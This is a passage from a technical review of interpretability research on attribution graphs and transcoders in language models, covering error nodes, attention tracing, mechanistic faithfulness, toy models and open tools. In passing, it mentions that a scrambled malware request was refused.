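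The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because a path doesn't count if it has an error node anywhere along it. Suppose a path has five steps, and at each step 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.90, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt. Shorter paths lose less influence to errors and are also easier to read. The researchers measure average path length from the prompt to the output, giving more weight to more influential paths.

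They published these figures for graphs of the 18-layer model, using dictionaries of 10 million features:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | A capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | A patent text | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | The same patent text | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each figure describes a single graph, and the path lengths are averages over the paths in that graph, not over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also compared averages over 260 prompts, but show these averages only in charts. They report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders was the biggest improvement in method, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

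The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that the CLT explains each step only slightly better. Its higher replacement score seems to come mostly from having fewer steps. If every step kept the share given by the completeness score, paths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. A higher replacement score also doesn't prove that a graph is more accurate, because the CLT could raise its score by skipping steps that the original model takes.

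Errors can hide almost all of a model's computation on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features for being unable to answer a question. An ordinary graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show this, because the suppressed features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features active on either prompt. This method works only if researchers already have an idea of what to compare.

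### What frozen attention hides

The graph for the "DAG" acronym shows almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. This omission matters little in that example, but they found many prompts for which it made the graphs "essentially useless".

One of these prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied this word instead of another. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had explained how induction heads do this kind of copying in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their newer method could seem like a regression in this case.

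Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chooses B. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Investigating further by hand, the researchers established that attention controlled the choice, because the answer couldn't change while they kept attention frozen. They also found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. Activating these on option C made Haiku answer C. But they didn't know whether those features helped direct the attention heads or whether another mechanism worked in parallel. Their best guess was that a head attends to an option marked as correct and copies its letter.

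### Adding attention in July 2025

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where attention heads look. A head gives each earlier position a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention. The score depends on the residual stream at the current position, *x*(*q*), and at the earlier one, *x*(*k*):

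score = *x*(*q*)ᵀ W_QK *x*(*k*)

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over *i* and *j* of *f*ᵢ(*q*) *f*ⱼ(*k*) × (*d*ᵢᵀ W_QK *d*ⱼ) + terms involving biases and errors

Each term is a QK attribution, which measures how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raise or lower the score. If a feature for needing an answer has an activation of 2, a feature for correct answers has an activation of 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so the researchers sort the attributions by size and read the largest.

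In 2024, Ge and colleagues had matched features on the query and key sides in a similar way in GPT-2 Small. To use the idea in attribution graphs, Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. CLTs make this difficult because information can pass through many combinations of heads between features that are several layers apart. At each layer, the information can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so with ten heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 11⁵, or about 160,000, possible paths.

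The researchers avoided this problem by using features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They tried three kinds of dictionary:

| Dictionary | How it describes attention |
|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | Replaces attention layers with features that combinations of heads carry between positions |
| SAEs on attention outputs, alongside transcoders | Adds features after each attention layer |
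| SAEs on the residual stream | Describes the whole stream at each layer |

They chose residual-stream SAEs, which Templeton and colleagues had used on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. With the other two options, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The July graphs therefore use SAE features rather than CLT features.

For two SAE features in neighbouring layers, the part of the edge that passes through head *h* is:

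head loading = *a*ₛ *a*ₜ × (*v*ₜᵀ O_h V_h *v*ₛ) × attention from *t*'s position to *s*'s position

Here *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ are the features' directions, and the product of O_h and V_h is the head's OV matrix. Researchers first use the loadings to find which heads matter for an edge, then use QK attributions to explain why those heads attended to that position.

This choice brought back the problem that transcoders had solved. An MLP block now lies between the features at one layer and those at the next, so the edges through it are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. At this point, the team had one kind of feature that suited MLP blocks and another that suited attention, but no single dictionary that worked well for both.

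### What the new graphs explained

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads gave high scores to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. This relied on an earlier group of heads, which passed information from "Aunt" to "Sally" in response to a match between a feature for first names and a feature for titles that come before names.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the feature for names of aunts and uncles only where it affected these heads' attention scores. Once they removed it, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the other heads more than halved the number they had to change, so the researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later ones compensate.

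This mechanism uses broader categories than the one Elhage and colleagues described, in which a head matches the current token with an earlier position's record of the token before it. Haiku seems to use both. When the aunt's name was "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the features for aunts' names matched each other. The two matches contributed independently to the score for "Sue".

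For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported the team's earlier guess. The important heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers report that they confirmed this mechanism by weakening the correct-answer features on option B and strengthening them on A or C. They still couldn't fully explain how Haiku recognizes 1945 as correct. The correct-answer features seem to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the links between the relevant tokens.

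QK attributions also helped explain how Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had assumed that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

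To test this, the researchers weakened one feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the input to these heads' attention scores. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and Haiku's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23.

The eigenvalues of W_QK, which partly describe whether a head favours similar or opposite vectors, tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. The researchers could calculate these eigenvalues from the model's weights, without SAEs or CLTs, so the distinction between the two groups is less likely to be an artefact of the features used to find it.

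### What QK attributions leave unexplained

A high score for one position doesn't guarantee that a head will attend to it, because its share of attention also depends on the scores of the other positions. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", researchers may also need to explain why it didn't attend to other names. QK attributions provide the scores for every position, including the negative contributions, but researchers still have to look through them by hand to find the ones that matter.

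The examples also ignore word order. If a text mentions two aunts, a head should probably attend to the more recent one. Many models add position information while calculating attention scores, after the point where SAEs read the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues say their approach can extend to such models, but they leave the role of position in induction for later work. They also don't know how many kinds of mismatch the discordance heads can detect, or exactly what information these heads pass on.

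Researchers can also look for features in the query-key space itself instead of taking them from a dictionary trained on the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this for two known types of attention mechanism, one based on categories of meaning and the other on linking related items in a text. It divides attention scores into contributions from the features it finds and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained.

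## Whether the replacement model works as the original does (2025 to 2026)

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It explains the original model only if the two reach their answers in the same way, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. Matching outputs don't establish this, because two systems can produce the same output by different steps, as two sorting algorithms can when they order the same list.

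SAEs carry less risk of misrepresenting how the model computes, because an SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed. If its features are clear and add up to roughly that vector, they are a valid account of what the vector contains, even if they explain little about the next step. A transcoder describes the next step itself. It can have clear features and make accurate predictions on ordinary text but still be wrong about how the model gets from input to output. The transcoder may then diverge from the model on unusual inputs, and a reader couldn't tell this from the graph.

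Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, looked back on the team's move from modelling representations to modelling computation. "I think we underappreciated what a radical change this was," he wrote, adding that this was certainly true of himself. He published the note in August 2025, five months after the circuit-tracing paper, and asked readers to treat it like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

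### A transcoder that memorizes what the model does not

Olah built a case with a known right answer. His "model" takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two simple features per number do this exactly, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). He trained a transcoder on random lists in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these features.

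Olah then repeated one list, three ones followed by zeros, many times in the data. The model has no special mechanism for this list and handles its three ones separately. But when the list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that responds to the whole list and outputs it, which he calls a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer activated on the repeated list.

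The sparsity penalty favors memorizing the repeated list. The faithful solution has three active features on that list, for a penalty of about 3λ, while a single datapoint feature can replace all three for a penalty of about λ. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often the list recurred and how strong the penalty was.

A simplified datapoint feature computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs:

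| First three inputs | True outputs | Outputs from the datapoint feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The feature gives exactly the right outputs for the repeated list, but an attribution graph for that list would trace the first output to all three inputs. In the original model, the first output depends only on the first input, so lowering the third input doesn't change the first output.

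Real training data also contains texts that recur many times, such as software licences. A language model may well memorize some of these itself, in which case a datapoint feature would be faithful to the model. Faithful and unfaithful datapoint features are hard to tell apart because they activate on the same text and predict the same output.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The second row of the table suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. A grid called the Jacobian records this, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. Near the repeated list, the two Jacobians for the first three numbers are:

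| | Effect of *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ in the model | Effect of *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ through the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Six entries differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6, although the output error on the list is zero. Olah proposed adding this squared difference to the transcoder's loss. The Jacobian of a real MLP block would have millions of entries for every token, so he compared how the two networks respond to a small step in a random direction. The squared difference between their responses, averaged over many directions, is proportional to the squared difference between their Jacobians. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the ordinary features for the repeated list remained slightly distorted.

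Olah gave two reasons for caution. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets. These features add a lot to the Jacobian while barely activating, so some sparsity penalties hardly penalize them. Researchers on adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones left over from superposition. A good transcoder should omit the nine small ones.

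In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, Shabalin and Piotrowski later measured Jacobians on real language models. At layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a single-layer transcoder and the MLP block had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copy one of the block's own neurons. Those features alone reached the same 0.3, and all the others together reached about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results.

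As Olah pointed out, nobody knows what a faithful transcoder should score when the model uses superposition, so the 0.3 is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks. The comparison between features also somewhat favors those that copy neurons. The Jacobian of an MLP block is a sum of one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron will match part of it almost automatically.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also have evidence that doesn't depend on Jacobians. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In a pair with a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for about 14% of feature activity. If the rest described parts of the model's mechanism, one would expect more of them to appear in both transcoders. They also kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a small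 linear correction on top. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. So some of what a transcoder learns in order to reduce its reconstruction error seems to make little difference to what the model does.

### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues define faithfulness by the effects of interventions. If the local replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original, the same change to both should have the same effects. They ran three kinds of test in March 2025.

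In the first, they switched off each feature in turn in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output changed. A feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation strength did.

In the second test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence score of one feature on another with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation, which measures whether two rankings agree, was 0.72 on average over the 20 prompts. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the connections that matter most. It gives little information about the sizes of the effects, since it compares only ranks, and none about whether one feature raises or lowers another, since influence scores ignore the sign.

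In the third and strictest test, the researchers made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original, then compared their internal states layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two arrows of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 point about 37 degrees apart, and the squared distance between them is 0.4 times the squared length of either. The figures are therefore consistent with effects that were equal in size but differed moderately in direction.

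After several more layers, the directions drifted further apart, and the sizes diverged so badly that Ameisen and colleagues called the effect potentially catastrophic. They suspect that frozen normalization caused the difference in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a disturbance and the local replacement model doesn't.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Scaling up a CLT improves what the training loss measures but, on this evidence, doesn't improve faithfulness.

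Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the change, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues thought the CLT's shorter paths might explain the difference. Neither was clearly more faithful under this test.

These results seem to conflict with the case studies on addition and rhyme, where interventions mostly had the predicted effects. Those predictions held partly because suppressing a feature almost always weakens the features it feeds directly. If the researchers hold the altered MLP outputs fixed up to the layer where one of those features reads the residual stream, that feature is guaranteed to weaken.

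Only the knock-on effects test the graph, because they occur only if the original model's own MLP blocks transmit them. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that their graphs give far more detailed predictions than their interventions tested, since they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the result. They conclude that the circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with substantial room for improvement.

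### Copenhagen, Denmark and the steps between them

Olah saw one limit on how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the original model's. The transcoder replaces the model one step at a time, so it must produce the right result after each layer using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to have the same contents in memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm.

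A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens this limit. It still has to predict every MLP output, but it can predict the output of layer 15 from a feature at layer 1, so one nonlinear step can replace many.

Ameisen and colleagues had already found an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct completion is Denmark. In the PLT graph, information passes along a seven-step path made entirely of features for Copenhagen. The CLT graph collapses all of these into features at layer 1.

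If the later layers only amplify the name, the CLT's version is better. It is easier to read and more robust, because a single missing feature in a long chain stops a researcher from tracing it further. But in the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a feature for Denmark, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph can't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the interaction also occurs in the original model.

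### How a CLT can skip a step

The Copenhagen example doesn't show which graph is right, because nobody knows what the model really does with the prompt. Lange and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting a model's weights by hand, so they knew what it computed. They presented the work, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

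Their toy model takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. It works out whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons, which detect the four ways in which a pair can differ:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

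*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four first-layer neurons are at 1 and *i* is 1. Otherwise *i* is 0. The inputs, the intermediate results and the answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the real neuron does. The CLT never activated a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, including one for each of the four inputs that make the answer true, and produced the answer directly from the inputs.

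Erasing one intermediate result shows why this matters. Suppose that *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, and that someone sets *e* to zero after the first layer has run:

| | *e* | *g* | *i* in the model | *i* according to the CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *e* erased | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model's answer changes because it depends on *e*, but the CLT's answer stays the same because its features depend only on the original inputs. A graph built from this CLT would show the intermediate results, but no edges would lead from them to the answer.

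The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this. The CLT already needs active first-layer features to predict *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. Giving those features a second output direction adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas an active second-layer feature adds about λ. A lookup table may need many more features in total, but the penalty counts only active ones.

A lookup table is easy to build for 16 possible inputs. Lange and colleagues accept that building one might be infeasible for the far more varied inputs of a language model, in which case a CLT would have to learn the real steps. They looked for signs of skipping in real models and reported three.

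When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were trained on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The PLTs had similar numbers throughout. Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, built for several dozen prompts with transcoders that other researchers had released, also differed. All layers contributed about equally to the output in the PLT graphs, while nearly all of the contribution in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

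Both findings fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. A perfectly faithful CLT would also shift activity towards early layers, because CLTs are designed to replace a chain of repeated features with one early feature. Counting features by layer therefore can't distinguish this useful merging from harmful skipping.

The third and more telling sign involves the MIT License, a standard software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorized it and predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the PLT graph, two groups of features produce this prediction. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Lange and colleagues tested the verb features on new text and found that they activated on 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 others. When the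 researchers made these features' activations negative, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", both in the MIT License and in a licence they had made up.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, where the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to the first two layers. A researcher using the PLT graph would conclude that the model applies general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorized text, while one using the CLT graph would conclude that the model simply looks up the answer. Lange and colleagues grant that the CLT could be right and that the grammar could be an artifact of the PLT. However, the steering results are evidence against an artifact, since the verb features had a specific grammatical effect even on text the model had never seen.

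Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two openly available CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful, but describe the analysis as preliminary.

Readers of the work by Lange and colleagues raised several objections. One asked for inputs on which the toy model and the CLT give different outputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, because he cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. In the researcher's example, two programs multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other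 by the method taught in school, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

Another reader pointed out that a one-layer network can compute the same function, and wondered whether it matters that the CLT found one. It does if the CLT is meant to show how the original model solves the task. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. This objection is stronger, because one missing feature in one CLT doesn't show how often the loss causes such gaps. Lange and colleagues said they were working on more cases.

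### Which errors interventions catch

The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model, where a mechanism that exists only in the replacement will usually fail. In the rhyming experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers suppressed Haiku's "rabbit" features, and Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". The original model's own layers produced the new words, so the suppression could not have had this effect if the planning existed only in the CLT.

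Interventions are much less likely to reveal a skipped step. Suppose a model computes B from A and C from B, but the graph has an edge straight from A to C. Suppressing A will reduce C in the original model, as the graph predicts, so the experiment will seem to confirm the graph. In the Boolean model, changing *a* from 1 to −1 makes the answer false whether or not *e* is an intermediate step. To discover the mistake, a researcher would have to disturb B while leaving A alone, but would have no reason to look for B based on the graph.

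A skipped step therefore affects some conclusions more than others. It wouldn't undermine the finding that Haiku represents a rhyme before writing the line, but it could oversimplify the account of how Haiku arrived at that rhyme. It would matter most for questions such as whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer, because skipping steps makes reasoning look like recall.

Lange and colleagues suggest testing a CLT feature that writes to several layers by cutting the connection between those layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers were only reinforcing the same information, and break if one layer was using what another had computed. This test is easy in the toy model, where each quantity has its own direction, and much harder in a language model.

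Transcoders can misdescribe a computation, but that doesn't make SAEs, which don't model the computation, a better guide to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a test model whose true features were known in advance. The directions that transcoder features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher with other settings and training variants. The test didn't cover features that write to multiple layers, where the problem found by Lange and colleagues arises.

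### Attempts to train for faithfulness

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to change the CLT's penalty, though they had not tested this. The existing penalty joins a feature's output directions into one long vector and uses its length, so writing to 16 layers counts four times as much as writing to one. The new penalty would add up the lengths of the separate directions, so writing to 16 layers would count 16 times as much. A researcher who replied to them had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

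The cap on the penalty may explain this. With a scaling constant of 4 and an activation of 1, the two versions give tanh(16) and tanh(64) for a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers. Both are almost exactly 1, so the penalty is about λ either way. Applying the cap to each layer separately would raise the penalty to about 16λ. But the increase would affect features that merge repeated information as well as features that skip steps, and merging repeated information is the reason for using a CLT.

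Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of combinations of reading and writing layers from 3,240 to about 400, and CLTs would also take far less compute to train. Features could still skip steps within those five layers. Lange and colleagues present the idea as a way to prevent the worst cases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski set the initial encoder of each feature in a single-layer transcoder to the direction that one of the model's neurons responds to, plus some noise, and then trained as usual. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also converged faster and left fewer dead features. The method keeps a transcoder closer to the model's own neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski say it is still unclear whether the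 transcoder faithfully describes the model's computation.

Researchers have also begun to report internal checks alongside output accuracy. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used sparse transcoders to capture how the MLP blocks of a reasoning model differ from those of its base model. With about ten active features, the adapted model disagreed with the reasoning model's top prediction on 9.2% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the base model. The researchers then replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The outputs moved steadily closer to the reasoning model's as they kept more of its original layers. This suggests that each adapted layer reproduces what the corresponding original layer does. If later layers had instead learned to correct earlier mistakes, they would have done worse when those mistakes were gone.

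Goodfire's VPD, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, makes faithfulness part of the training objective. It splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter for a given token. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

Requiring this for every combination catches errors that a single test would miss. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing all the unneeded pieces at once could label both as unused. Removing one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as part of the mechanism. There are too many combinations to try, so training tests random ones and uses an adversarial search to find the most damaging ones.

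Goodfire tested the result on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The gap between the outputs of the reduced model and the original, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. A long enough search could therefore still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal severely distorted the model's output. The paper argues that complete robustness might not be desirable, so it remains undecided how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

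## Which units of analysis researchers have used since (mid-2025 to 2026)

Researchers continued to use SAEs alongside CLTs. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic used CLT features to work out which changes inside a model would change its behaviour. In its next update, a month later, Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". By then the team had also published work that depended on neither SAEs nor CLTs. Outside groups that adopted attribution graphs kept using transcoders, though many preferred a separate one for each layer.

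### Open tools and the choice of transcoder

Two months after its circuit-tracing paper, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it while in the company's fellows program, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph without installing software. By the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published their joint report with other labs, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there.

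The first release used per-layer transcoders (PLTs). For Gemma 2 2B, these came from Gemma Scope, a project that had already trained them. Support for CLTs came later. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which a third party uploaded to this directory of Python software, lists the transcoders that users can load:

| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
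| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | Yes |

The most obvious reason to choose PLTs is that they need less memory to train. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a CLT's decoder directions take up most of the memory used during training. Researchers must also train all of a CLT's layers together, whereas they can train PLTs a few layers at a time.

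Goodfire built its graphs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and EleutherAI's separate graph library supports them too. The main argument for CLTs is still their better replacement scores. At Meta, Zhao and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the TopK rule, which circuit-tracer now supports.

The joint report also tested the incremental CLT, a design that needs less computation. Matching features in different layers share the same direction for writing to each later layer, so the researchers can add up their activations first and decode them once. This can take as little computation as a PLT with the same number of features. On GPT-2, incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With an added skip connection, they matched CLTs, a result the researchers were still investigating.

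Lindsey and colleagues also worked out how much to simplify a graph through training and how much through pruning. A very sparse transcoder gives a small graph directly, while a less sparse one gives a larger graph that needs more pruning. They got the best results with transcoders that had 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted in the final graph.

Other groups changed the unit itself. By April 2026, the research group OpenMOSS had added attention features to its transcoder graphs (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). These graphs show which pairs of features led an attention feature to move information from one position to another. At Anthropic, Kamath and colleagues had given up on a similar combination because errors accumulated. OpenMOSS built its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than Haiku.

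OpenAI trained a sparse-weight model on Python code. Researchers can study the model's own neurons and residual-stream channels, and two researchers have begun to interpret individual weights. Studying these parts directly removes the risk that a dictionary misrepresents the model, but it only works for models trained to have sparse weights.

### What the outside replications found

In the joint report, graphs of small open models mostly made sense. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and Mueller found that Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, and uses them when it reads fragments like "Because the suspect changed the file", where the suspect may have edited the file or "the file" may begin a new clause. When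 they changed these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

Some graphs were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the models combined several rough rules or the transcoder had split one rule into pieces.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more demanding test because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied the mechanism. They found neurons in GPT-2 Small that, on the later-year task, promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

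Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each of the model's 12 layers and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers then took the most influential features and measured how strongly each one promoted every possible answer for every possible starting year. Five of them show the range:

| Starting years that matter | Answers the feature promotes |
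|---|---|
| Little effect | Above about 12, and especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

The CLT had found relevant features without the specially designed experiments used in the earlier study. But none of these five features applies the "greater than" rule in general. The first promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90, and the fourth works against the right answer. The feature for even numbers also responds to the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites more broadly.

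Goodfire compares its narrowest features to special-case lookups. They resemble the memorizing features in Olah's toy model, though this experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself works through special cases. Some of the difference from Hanna, Liu and Variengien's earlier study may come from the method. Goodfire chose its features from a graph of one prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the answer in isolation. On ordinary text, the feature tied to 1711 also responded to many other numbers.

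The joint report describes a more general form of this problem. Transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not the way the model arranges it. For example, the number directions that Kantamneni and Tegmark found form a spiral, and models seem to add numbers by rotating along it. A transcoder can cover the spiral with separate features for small groups of numbers and still predict the right outputs.

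### Transcoders for images

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues applied CLTs to two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that splits a picture into patches and processes each as a token, along with an extra token that summarizes the whole picture. The researchers wanted to know how much each layer contributes to the final result, which SAEs can't show.

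Their CLTs explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Classification didn't suffer when CLTs replaced the MLP blocks in the later layers, or when they did so at every layer for the summary token alone. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers' contributions to the final representation largely preserved accuracy, while removing the most important one reduced it substantially.

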